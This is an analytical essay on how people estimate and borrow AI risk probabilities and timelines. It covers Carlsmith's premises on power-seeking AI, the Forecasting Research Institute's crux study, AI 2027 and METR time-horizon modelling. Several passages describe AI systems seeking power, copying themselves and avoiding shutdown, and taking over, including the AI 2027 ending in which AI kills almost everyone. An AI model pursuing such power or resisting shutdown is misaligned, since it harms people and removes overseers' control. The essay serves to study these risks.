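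Speakers also mean different things by the same words. "Doom" can mean human extinction, permanent loss of control or the collapse of civilisation, as *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out, and there is no standard method for calculating its probability. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has said he thinks extinction is perhaps five times less likely than an extremely bad outcome of some kind. Someone with that view who put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 20% would put the chance of extinction at 4%.

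### The same 20% from different worlds

Many people now borrow p(doom) figures from lists of what famous people have said. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, took their figures from a list kept by the campaign group PauseAI. They wanted to break each figure into steps but knew of no expert estimates for them. So they made up step probabilities that roughly reproduced each total, and warned readers not to attribute these to the people on the list.

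Their formula has four inputs: the chance that transformative AI arrives in the period (p₁), that it takes over the main decisions (p₂), that its goals are wrong from the start (p₃), and that it starts with good goals but can't be corrected when they later go wrong (p₄).

p(doom) = p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄

Setting all four to 50% gives 19%, and setting them to 100%, 30%, 30% and 50% gives 20%. Someone with the first set of beliefs thinks transformative AI may well not arrive in time to matter, while someone with the second is sure it will and expects humans to stay in charge of it. A listener who hears "about 20%" from both will think they agree, even though they should prepare for quite different things.

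### Carlsmith's six premises

Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), a report he wrote at Open Philanthropy, gives the steps behind his overall estimate as well as the estimate itself. Other researchers have reused the report's structure. For example, *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches its own claims to Carlsmith's premises.

Carlsmith considers AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They also make plans to achieve objectives, and understand what they could gain from having power over people. His premises all concern the period up to 2070, and each probability after the first assumes that the earlier premises are true:

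1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems (65%).
2. There are strong incentives to build them (80%).
3. It is much harder to build ones that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy (40%).
4. Some deployed systems do seek power in this way, and together cause over $1 trillion of damage (65%).
5. The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%).
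6. This loss is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be (95%).

The total is

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

or about 5%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%, so anyone who still quotes 5% in deference to him is using a figure he has abandoned. His note on the change gave only the new total, which doesn't help a reader work out which premises had become more likely.

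The 5% is also narrower than most people's idea of p(doom) because it stops at 2070 and leaves out people's misuse of AI, though it doesn't require anybody to die. Carlsmith called the estimate "highly-unstable" and said it moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood. He also worried that most of the people he discussed the subject with, many of them friends and colleagues, were already concerned about it.

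### How small disagreements multiply

Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five premises raises the total from 5% to 12%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 1.8%. Few people could defend 40% over 50% for a question like premise 3, so the calculation can't justify choosing one total in that range over another. Carlsmith's own low and high inputs gave totals of about 1% and 40%.

Several reviewers, including Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ben Garfinkel, put their own numbers into his structure. Lifland's figures are in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

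| Premise | Carlsmith | Lifland | Kokotajlo | Garfinkel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasible by 2070 | 65% | 65% | 77% | 30% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 80% | 90% | 90% | 80% |
| 3. Hard to align | 40% | 75% | 75% | 15% |
| 4. Over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 90% | 90% | 50% |
| 5. Humanity loses power | 40% | 80% | 95% | 30% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 95% | 95% | 98% | 75% |
| Product | 5% | 30% | 44% | 0.4% |

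Lifland and Carlsmith give the same figure for timing, and none of Lifland's other figures is more than twice Carlsmith's, yet Lifland's total is nearly six times as high. Kokotajlo's overall estimate was 65%, well above the product of his six answers, so even a full list of a person's inputs may not explain their conclusion. The reviewers' totals ranged from 0.00002% to more than 77%.

A range like this makes it hard to defer to several people at once. If a reader gives 90% of the weight to Carlsmith's original 5% and 10% to a reviewer at 77%, the weighted average is about 12%, more than half of which comes from the reviewer's estimate. Averaging the logarithms of the odds instead gives about 7%. The method of averaging rarely matters this much when a reader adds one outlier to a panel of date forecasts.

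### Steps to disaster or steps to survival

Carlsmith's calculation lists things that must go wrong for disaster to happen. Eliezer Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Nate Soares think it more natural to list things that must go right to avoid it. Soares's conditions in *AGI ruin scenarios are likely (and disjunctive)* (2022) include that a leading developer has enough time to align its system, researchers spot every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and managers can tell real solutions from fake ones. He puts the chance of ruin within our lifetimes above 90%. EA Forum's *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* calls Carlsmith's approach conjunctive, because all the conditions for catastrophe must hold, and Soares's disjunctive, because any one of several failures is enough.

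For somebody with moderate opinions, the estimated risk can depend heavily on whether the listed steps lead to disaster or to survival. Suppose a person gives each of six steps a 60% chance. If all six are needed for disaster, the chance of disaster is 0.6⁶, or about 5%. If all six are needed for survival, the chance of survival is about 5%, and the chance of disaster is about 95%.

A consistent person would get the same answer either way, but people are reluctant to give very high or very low probabilities to individual steps. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (2021), Soares calls this error the "multi-stage fallacy". Someone who tries to sound reasonably uncertain will tend towards 50% on each step, and six steps at 50% multiply to 1 in 64 whatever the subject. Carlsmith had also restated his argument as steps to safety, but any one of those steps was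 enough for humanity to be fine. Soares objected that this kept the original bias. He wanted Carlsmith to compare all the conditions required for disaster with all those required for survival.

The steps also depend on each other. Suppose humanity is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling AI, and each of six steps has a 10% chance of going wrong if humanity is competent and a 90% chance if it isn't. Overall, each step has a 50% chance of going wrong. If the steps were independent, all six would go wrong 1.6% of the time, but because they share a cause, the figure is 27%. To multiply correctly, a person would have to raise the second step from 50% to 82% after assuming that the first had gone wrong, and most people probably don't adjust by that much.

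Soares accepts that the same correction applies to his list. He says the chance of survival is higher than the product of the separate chances, because a world that solves one problem is more likely to solve the others. But he expects the common cause to be incompetence, and says the only thing he already knows of that could invalidate his whole argument is a sudden improvement in how competently humanity handles AI. The blogger titotal objected in the comments that the list never mentions the assumption that an early rogue AI would certainly defeat humanity.

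Carlsmith replied to Soares that some predictions really do need many things to happen. For example, it is very unlikely that someone will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while being eaten by a shark. He thought the skill lay in dividing an argument into as many steps as it really has. He also doubted that the catastrophes his premises miss make up close to half of the risk.

Much of their disagreement remains when they use the same framing. When Soares filled in Carlsmith's own six premises, he got 69%, compared with 77% for a three-premise version. Some of the remaining gap is there because they disagree about how governments would respond to a smaller AI disaster. Carlsmith expects a strong reaction, like the ones to the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island. Soares points to COVID-19, after which governments still hadn't banned risky research on viruses.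 He also thinks few AI systems would be capable of a trillion dollars of damage without being capable of killing everyone, so a smaller disaster may never happen first. Carlsmith had some sympathy with that point and was considering changing premise 5.

A reader borrowing from either of them would do best to estimate both the chance of survival and the chance of disaster, with a separate list of requirements for each. If the two estimates add up to much more or less than 100%, they are inconsistent, and deferring to someone else's total won't make them consistent.

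### What the two sides disagree about

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought 11 sceptics and 11 concerned experts together for eight weeks to look for "cruxes", questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their minds about the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, 2024) reports that nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31.

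The sceptics' median estimate moved from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's from 25% to 20%. Even that drop may have had little to do with arguments. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention after the release of GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so simple misunderstanding probably doesn't explain the disagreement.

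One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow a typical gap of 22.7 percentage points by 1.2 points. Most of the disagreement will therefore probably remain after 2030.

Both groups were about 90% confident that AI would surpass humans in nearly all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Their estimates of the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% and 30%. So a p(doom) for 2100 partly measures how quickly someone expects the world to change, and treating it as a measure of technical difficulty exaggerates how far apart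 the groups are.

Another strong crux for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds by 2030. The researchers think this is mainly because people they trust would probably change their minds only if there were new evidence. But if many people wait for each other in this way, a whole group could be slow to react.

The organisers had chosen participants who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap isn't typical. Open Philanthropy paid for the study, and its staff recommended some of the concerned participants.

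Another possible explanation is that sceptics don't know the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, about 10% of those contacted. Their answers clustered into two views of AI, as a controllable tool or as an uncontrollable agent. Only 21% knew much about instrumental convergence, the idea that preserving themselves and gaining resources would help AI systems achieve very different goals. People who knew less about safety research tended to worry less.

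That is weak evidence that ignorance explains why people think the risks are overstated. The correlation between that opinion and knowing about instrumental convergence was −0.23, which accounts for only about 5% of the variation in opinion. Worry may also lead people to read more about safety. Field gave each participant one of four short texts, including a control article that didn't mention existential risk, and found no clear change in opinion afterwards. One short text is a weak test, but in the other study, eight weeks of discussion didn't change many minds either.

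Field asked respondents whether they agreed with statements, not for probabilities, and the answers show that a label like "concerned" is not very informative. Of the respondents, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both.

People inside AI safety disagree too. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI, draws on interviews with 17 specialists between March 2023 and February 2024, who were asked to set aside other people's opinions as far as possible. Seven accepted the story of a takeover by misaligned AI to some degree and two rejected it. The other eight may not have taken a side, because the interviews didn't all cover the same topics. Some participants worried more about instability, extreme inequality or a gradual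 loss of human influence. Nobody from MIRI was available, and everyone interviewed already took existential risk at least somewhat seriously, so the field as a whole is probably even more divided. Someone who defers to "AI safety researchers" about difficulty still has to choose which danger the estimate is about.

### Whether governments should use these numbers

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. Their 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argues that these estimates have no sound basis. An insurer can count past accidents, and an astronomer can use physics to work out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth. AI has never caused human extinction, and there is no established theory from which to calculate the probability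 that it will. Forecasters must therefore rely on personal judgement, and nobody can measure how good that judgement is about an event that has never happened. Giving a guess as a number makes it look like a measurement. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government should give citizens reasons they can examine before it restricts what they may do, and they prefer policies that would help even if the risk were negligible.

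The evidence about disagreement supports much of this. After months of discussion in the persuasion tournament, superforecasters' and AI experts' estimates still differed by a factor of about eight, and the estimates of Carlsmith's reviewers differed by much more.

A government that ignores the numbers still has to decide how much to spend on safety. Carlsmith points out that decisions about the future often amount to bets on it, even if nobody states the odds. He prefers rough probabilities to phrases like "significant risk" because they make it easier to see where people disagree. Growiec and Prettner instead ask how much a society should pay to avoid extinction. In their economic model, it should pay a lot even if the probability of extinction is low. If there is no limit to how much better off growth can make people, the society may prefer to gamble on transformative AI, but it would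 still pay a great deal to reduce the risk. One of the Forecasting Research Institute's sceptics likewise thought a 1% chance of most people dying called for the same response as a 25% chance.

These replies support measures whose burden is small compared with the possible loss, such as research and testing. They give weaker support to a long ban on advanced AI, which might look sensible at Lifland's 30% and excessive at Garfinkel's 0.4%. Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against such a ban, because the whole case for it could rest on a number that nobody can check. The objection is weaker against using Carlsmith's premises to decide what to investigate, since that doesn't require anyone to trust his overall probability.

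### What 2026 added to the premises

Recent evidence bears most directly on the early premises. AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories, and METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. Both make the 65% estimate for premise 1 by 2070 look low. The use of AI to write code also suggests that companies have strong incentives to build systems that plan and act on their own.

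The evidence on premise 3 is mixed. METR agreed that Anthropic's July models posed little catastrophic risk, mainly because they weren't capable enough rather than because the company's safeguards or training had made them safe. In its October 2026 review of Anthropic's claims about misalignment, METR called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Someone who had taken the low risk as a sign that alignment is easy would have misread it, and the reassurance from limited capability will weaken as the models improve.

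Anthropic's research gives some reason for optimism. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. The models' misbehaviour fell to about zero on a test that put them in very different fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test also improved the test score but didn't help on separate audits. In December, though, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often affect only narrow situations. So good behaviour can carry over to new situations, but developers can't yet rely on this happening. The later premises also concern systems far more capable than the ones in these experiments.

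Suppose a reader responds by raising premise 1 from 65% to 90% and lowering premise 3 from 40% to 30%. The total hardly moves, from 5.1% to 5.3%, although both beliefs have changed a good deal. The reader should also check whether the second change still makes sense after the first. Carlsmith chose 40% partly because 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment. If the systems he described arrive around 2030, researchers will have had less than ten years.

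## AI 2027: a scenario that readers took for a forecast

The AI Futures Project published AI 2027 in April 2025. The scenario is a month-by-month story in which AI overtakes people during 2027, and many readers took the year in its title for the group's forecast.

In Astral Codex Ten's summary at the launch, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026, and in 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research itself. AI passes human level in the middle of that year and reaches superintelligence by early 2028, meaning it far outperforms the best people at every cognitive task. Meanwhile, China steals the leading American model and an arms race begins. The scenario has two endings. In the darker one, which Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* quotes, AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030 because people are in the way of its factories and solar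 panels. The other ending is better for humanity, but the technology advances almost as dramatically.

Readers had some reason to defer to the authors. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, Daniel Kokotajlo published a five-year forecast called "What 2026 Looks Like", and Scott Alexander, who co-wrote AI 2027, thinks it got most things right. Eli Lifland ranked first in a forecasting programme run by the research organisation RAND. The authors counted almost a million visitors to their website in the first few weeks. According to tportal's *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* (2026), the American vice-president, JD Vance, alluded to the scenario in an interview in May 2025, while the psychologist Gary Marcus called it a work of fiction.

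### The story's date and the authors' dates

In the story, a "superhuman coder" arrives in March 2027. AI 2027 defines this as an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. At publication, Lifland's median for that milestone was 2030. For AGI, his median was 2031 and Kokotajlo's was 2028.

Kokotajlo later recalled that the team had set the story's date mainly by his median for AGI, which was 2027 when they started the first draft in January 2024. He moved his median to 2028 in February 2025. One of the authors explained in the comments on *analyzing a critique of the ai 2027 timeline forecasts* that by then it was too late to rewrite the story so that everything happened a year later.

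In the first footnote on the front page, the authors wrote that their median was somewhat later than the scenario's date and that the scenario showed "something like our mode". A forecaster could give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other year, and still put 70% on later years. But few people read footnotes, and the website has "2027" in its name.

The rest of the plot is even less likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the authors chose what they thought most likely on the big questions, such as whether AI would be misaligned, and then had to fill in details they knew were improbable. He recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the story's AIs end up with. If the date had a 25% chance and those goals had an independent 15% chance, the chance of both would be less than 4%.

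The confusion became public in January 2026, when the Guardian and several other papers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his prediction. In tportal's retelling, the full automation of coding had moved from 2027 to the early 2030s. Lifland and colleagues replied that the papers had compared an old mode with a new median. The papers had also mistaken the default result on the project's website for Kokotajlo's view, though it used Lifland's inputs at the time. Kokotajlo's median for AGI had actually moved from 2028 to December 2030, about two and a half years.

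### How METR measures a time horizon

The project's forecast of when the superhuman coder would arrive relied on METR's time horizons, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Bloom, Broadley and colleagues, 2025) introduced a few weeks before the scenario came out. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve showing how the model's success rate falls as the tasks take humans longer. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%.

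A one-hour horizon therefore means the model succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour, not that the model itself works for an hour. The 80% horizon is shorter because it requires more reliability. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model METR had measured in March 2025, the 50% horizon was about an hour and the 80% horizon about 15 minutes.

At that time, horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and perhaps every four months since 2024. After METR revised its tasks in early 2026, *METR Time Horizons* put growth at tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024, and forecast that it would slow again in 2026 or 2027. Growth hadn't slowed by November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks and a doubling time of about 3.6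 months, still about tenfold a year.

The horizon of any one model is much less certain than the trend. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 as 5 to 66 hours. The reanalysis in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a consistent error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short. For someone extending the trend, an error of that size would shift projected dates by only a little over four months at the current pace, because a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings.

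A larger uncertainty is whether success on METR's tasks carries over to ordinary work. All the tasks in the original set can be scored automatically, none involves working with other people or AI agents, and few penalize mistakes. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, concludes from these and other problems, including a small and biased sample of human testers, that the graph provides almost no evidence about whether AI will soon replace workers. That seems too strong, since AI now writes most of the leading laboratories' code. But METR's own results from November support part of the complaint. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

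### A curve that reaches infinity

The AI Futures Project built two models of when the superhuman coder would arrive. The simpler one extends METR's 80% horizon until it is long enough for the AI to count as a superhuman coder. It then adds some months for the AI to become cheap and fast, and shortens the total to account for AI speeding up AI research in the meantime. Lifland put the required horizon at 10 years. Nikola Jurkovic, the other main forecaster, had also worked on METR's measurements and put it at a month and a half.

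The forecasters gave about 45% of the weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They gave nearly as much to an ordinary exponential, and 10% to slower growth. The faster curve has an exact formula, although the forecasters described it only in words. Let H₀ be the starting horizon, T₀ the time that the first doubling takes, and a the fraction by which each doubling time shrinks. The second doubling takes T₀(1 − a), the third T₀(1 − a)², and so on. The first n doublings together take

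t = T₀ (1 − (1 − a)ⁿ) / a

Solving this for n gives the number of doublings after a time t, and the horizon is H₀ × 2ⁿ:

H(t) = H₀ (1 − at/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

The exponent is negative, so H grows without limit as the bracket approaches zero, which happens when t = T₀/a. The forecasters' central values were 15 minutes for H₀, 4.5 months for T₀ and 0.1 for a. With those values, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028. The table compares this curve with an ordinary exponential that starts at the same speed. The table excludes any effect of AI on the pace of research and uses a working year of 2,000 hours.

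| Months from the start | Every doubling takes 4.5 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 2.2 hours | 2.9 hours |
| 24 | 10 hours | 38 hours |
| 36 | 64 hours | 5 working years |
| 42 | 161 hours | 6,800 working years |
| 45 | 256 hours | Infinite |

The starting horizon doesn't appear in T₀/a, so the curve reaches infinity after 45 months whether AI's horizon starts at 15 minutes or a nanosecond. The required horizon also has little effect. Lifland's threshold is 80 times as long as Jurkovic's, a difference of 6.3 doublings. AI would reach Lifland's threshold about 28 months after Jurkovic's on the ordinary exponential, but less than eight months after it on the faster curve.

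The date depends almost entirely on T₀ and a. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. With a 5% reduction it would take 90 months, and with 15% it would take 30. Yet the original model used 10% in every simulation on the faster curve, with no allowance for uncertainty.

### titotal's critique and the authors' reply

In June 2025 the blogger titotal, who had also caught an error in one of the Forecasting Research Institute's reports, published a long critique of the timelines model, going through the code line by line. A computational physicist by training, titotal had been happy to wait for the predictions to fail, but saw the scenario spreading and people basing life decisions on it. The AI Futures Project replied briefly at the time and later at length in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, which gives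 its authors' views as of December 2025.

titotal's first target was the infinite curve. A model that gives nearly the same date for an AI that can work for 15 nanoseconds as for one that can manage 15 minutes seems to have ignored the evidence about today's AI. The authors answered that nobody should change the starting horizon alone. If doublings get quicker as AI becomes more capable, a much weaker AI should also start with a much longer doubling time, which moves the whole curve later. This is a good answer to the nanosecond example. It doesn't give anyone a reason to believe that doublings do get quicker, or that 10% is the right rate.

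AI 2027 gives two arguments for expecting time horizons to grow faster than exponentially. First, an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, because no human task would be too long for it, and an ordinary exponential never reaches infinity. The METR researchers made the same point in their original paper. Second, going from a one-minute to a two-minute horizon mostly requires specialised knowledge, while going from 1,000 years to 2,000 mostly requires planning and noticing mistakes. Those skills are useful in nearly every long task, so an AI that acquires them should improve on many long tasks at once.

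titotal doubted both. The forecasters' own write-up had conceded that even a superhuman AI might have a finite horizon, because METR grades an AI by whether it succeeds, not by whether it beats a person, and people also fail more often on longer tasks. titotal pointed out that the forecasters weren't willing to endorse their only argument for a curve that reaches infinity. Against the other argument, titotal objected that longer tasks come with fewer worked examples from which an AI could learn. The authors conceded that they had argued the case poorly at first, but they now thought they should have given the faster curve more than 45% of the weight.

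The arguments for a speed-up may be right about the distant future, but they don't settle when it starts. Lifland later estimated the difficulty of different doublings of the time horizon without looking at what his answers would imply. They implied that each doubling would take about 7% less time than the one before it between hours and weeks, and about 30% less between weeks and years. If the first doubling took 4.5 months, a constant 7% reduction would make the time horizon infinite after 64 months, and a constant 30% reduction would do so after 15. He settled on a median of 8% for the next forecasting model.

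Another of titotal's objections exposed a plain mistake. When titotal ran the model backwards, the results implied that a few years earlier AI had made AI research slower than having no AI at all. The authors traced this to a bug in how the code filled in the years between the present and the superhuman coder. With Lifland's inputs, AI multiplied the speed of research by 1.1 at the start and by 8.5 at the end. For the halfway point, the code took the geometric mean of these two numbers:

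√(1.1 × 8.5) ≈ 3.1

Lifland had meant to take the mean of the gains, 0.1 and 7.5, and then add one:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) ≈ 1.9

The published model had therefore assumed a much larger speed-up along the way than its author intended. Fixing this bug alone made its median nine months later. The fix also made the faster curve fit METR's older data much better, though the authors admitted this was partly luck, because they hadn't tested the fit before publishing.

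titotal found that the simulation for the more complicated model, which the forecasters preferred, never used the curve in their write-up. Each forecaster had instead typed in a range of dates by hand. The curve was fitted to scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, to estimate when AI would match the best human on it, and it depended on a guess that scores would level off a third above that mark. It gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027, while the one Lifland entered ran from September 2025 to January 2031.

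titotal at first called this a falsehood and wrote that the forecasters had left the hand-picked dates out of their write-up. They were in fact in one of its tables, and titotal retracted the charge and apologised, but still thought most readers would assume that the fitted curve drove the result. The authors agreed that they had been unclear and rewrote the passage.

They also apologised for a graph on AI 2027's website that showed METR's data with a curve rising steeply through 2027. Kokotajlo and Alexander had both posted versions of it with new models' results as weak evidence for their forecast. Neither forecasting model had produced the curve. Lifland had drawn it as a simplified illustration, and it contained a separate bug. The curve was higher in 2025 than a typical run of the real model, so a comparison with the real model would have made the new results look better for the authors.

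titotal ended with six curves that all arguably fit METR's 11 data points. Each came with a plausible story, such as that the fast growth since 2024 is the new normal or that progress will soon stall. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to ten years away to never. The authors said that this part of the critique would have been at home on their own blog.

The project paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson. The authors had first replied that the criticisms wouldn't significantly move their overall median, but later added that they might. After they addressed everything the two critics had found and made a few improvements of their own, the simpler model's median with Lifland's inputs moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

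The two sides disagreed most about what these numbers were for. titotal wanted strong theory or a good fit to past data before anybody acted on a model, and recommended plans that would work across a very wide range of futures. The authors replied that people anyway have to make choices that depend on AI's arrival, and that a rough model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. Both positions are reasonable, but a rough model can do harm if people take its precision seriously, and a simulation with dozens of charts looks more precise than a guess. The authors have since added a warning that the forecast relies substantially on intuitive judgement.

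### How the dates moved

The authors kept revising their forecasts, first to later dates and then to earlier ones. In the table, AGI means AI at least as good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Lifland cited corrections to the model and evidence that AI could slow programmers down |
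| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | Slower progress than in the scenario, and a new model |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | Faster progress in coding |

On the last day of 2025, AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) presented a new model that put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the old one had. Much of the difference arose because the project now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. Lifland's personal forecast moved less because he had never fully trusted the old model and had already added time for its unknown faults. His median for automating coding went from 2030 to early 2032, although the new milestone was slightly easier to reach.

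Three months later, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reversed about half of the change, moving Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Both had cut their estimates of METR's doubling time from 5.5 months, Kokotajlo to 4 and Lifland to 4.5. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, and he lowered the 80% horizon that he thought full automation would require from three years to one. That removes log₂ 3 ≈ 1.6 doublings, or about six months at four months each. So roughly a third of his 18-month revision came from changing his view of what full automation requires.

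The authors also compare the scenario with events. In August 2026 they judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures they counted and how they averaged them. The superhuman coder arrives 23 months after publication in the scenario, so a steady 90% pace would put it at about 26 months, in mid-2027, and a 70% pace at about 33 months, around the end of that year. The scenario predicted coding agents well. It was wrong that China's government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and it greatly overestimated how much attention the public would pay to AI.

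The results behind the average were very uneven. In August, AI's effect on the speed of AI research looked like one of the slowest measures, well behind the scenario, partly because the authors had come to think their starting estimate was too high. In November, METR found that progress at Anthropic had doubled in pace. The authors calculated that, if METR was right, the acceleration due to AI was five months ahead of the scenario, which made it look like one of the fastest measures. METR's plausible range for the speedup was 1.3 to 3 times, so the August assessment could still have been nearly right.

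Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the resulting forecasts in *Quickly, There's No Time*. All the project's forecasters now expected a "superhuman AI researcher", able to take over AI research entirely, in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. Lifland's median had previously been about 2030. The forecasters also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be able to do all white-collar work by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo had earlier given only about a 4% chance that progress would speed up as it did.

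Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50%, and worries that some people are treating superintelligence that year as their baseline. He also thinks much of the shift came late, since he had noted six weeks before METR's report that Anthropic put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more. Someone who followed the companies' statements could have reacted sooner than someone who waited for the AI Futures Project, but would have had to decide how far to trust those statements.

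### What someone who had borrowed the date should have done

Someone who read AI 2027 in April 2025 and told friends that AGI would arrive in 2027 could have corrected that date without new evidence, because a footnote gave later medians. They should have said 2028 if they were deferring to Kokotajlo, or 2031 if they were deferring to Lifland.

How much readers should have revised their forecasts after titotal's critique depends on why they believed the date. Kokotajlo's forecast was older than the published model, and most of the scenario was finished before METR's report came out. Someone who trusted his general judgement therefore had less reason to revise their forecast than someone convinced by the charts. Suppose a reader gave the simpler model a third of the weight and otherwise saw a 10% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Their overall estimate would have been 25% using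 the model's original result of 55%, and about 17% using the corrected 30%. The critique was a reason to lower the estimate but not to rule out the possibility.

Readers found it harder to know what to do in the months before the authors published the size of the correction. titotal didn't offer an alternative date, and most readers couldn't rerun the code. But they could still have recognized that several simple curves fitted the same data, and given more weight to both earlier and later years without deciding who had won the argument.

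In January 2026 the sensible response to the headlines was to check what the authors had written and move Kokotajlo's date by two and a half years, not by the larger jump the press reported. The April revision shows why it helps to borrow the reasoning along with the date. Someone who knew that the forecast depended on METR's doubling time could have seen the new measurements and started to move back before the authors did.

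By November, someone who had followed the authors faithfully would have moved their own dates later for nine months and then earlier for ten. Good forecasters move in both directions as evidence comes in, so this isn't a sign of bad forecasting. When Kokotajlo's median was 2030, his 80% interval ran from 2027 to beyond 2050, and all his revised medians from 2028 onwards fit inside it. But the revisions make any one median a poor basis for a plan that can't be changed. Mowshowitz now thinks a plan is bad if it assumes superintelligence won't arrive in 2027, or if it has no fallback should superintelligence take longer. Someone who had adopted that rule in April 2025 could have ignored most of the revisions.

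### Whether a flawed model can still come out right

After the revisions, the old model's uncorrected median of August 2027 is closer to what the authors now expect than its corrected median of November 2029. In August 2026 Lifland still thought his cautious forecast of 2030 looked better than the 2028 his preferred model had given, but three months later he expected a harder milestone in 2027.

A forecast can be accurate because its errors offset each other. The bug exaggerated how much AI would speed up research, which moved the date earlier. The starting doubling time of 4.5 months was longer than the 3.6 months METR has since measured, which moved the date later. Accuracy reached this way gives little reason to trust the model's structure or to expect its errors to cancel again.

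Its structure also hasn't had a real test yet. METR's 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 3 hours and 6 minutes for the Mythos preview about 14 months later. The faster curve gives 2.9 hours at that point, but an ordinary exponential fits just as well, since the increase amounts to 3.6 doublings, or one every 3.9 months. The results so far favour people who expected fast progress over those who expected slow progress, but they don't show that progress is following the curve titotal attacked.

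The two explanations soon lead to different predictions. After 24 months, in early 2027, the ordinary exponential gives about 18 hours and the faster curve 38, a gap that METR's wide intervals could easily hide. After 36 months, the figures are about 150 hours and five working years. Even a result near the higher figure wouldn't prove that doublings naturally get easier, because an ordinary exponential would also bend upwards if AI sped up AI research.

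A long horizon on METR's tasks might not mean that the superhuman coder has arrived either. Naam reports that between June and October 2026, the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time inside OpenAI grew much more slowly than the scenario or an extension of METR's trend would imply. If that continues, METR's horizons could reach years on schedule while companies still needed their engineers. The model's date for the superhuman coder would then be wrong even though it had forecast the growth in horizons correctly.

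## What borrowed forecasts do to research and funding

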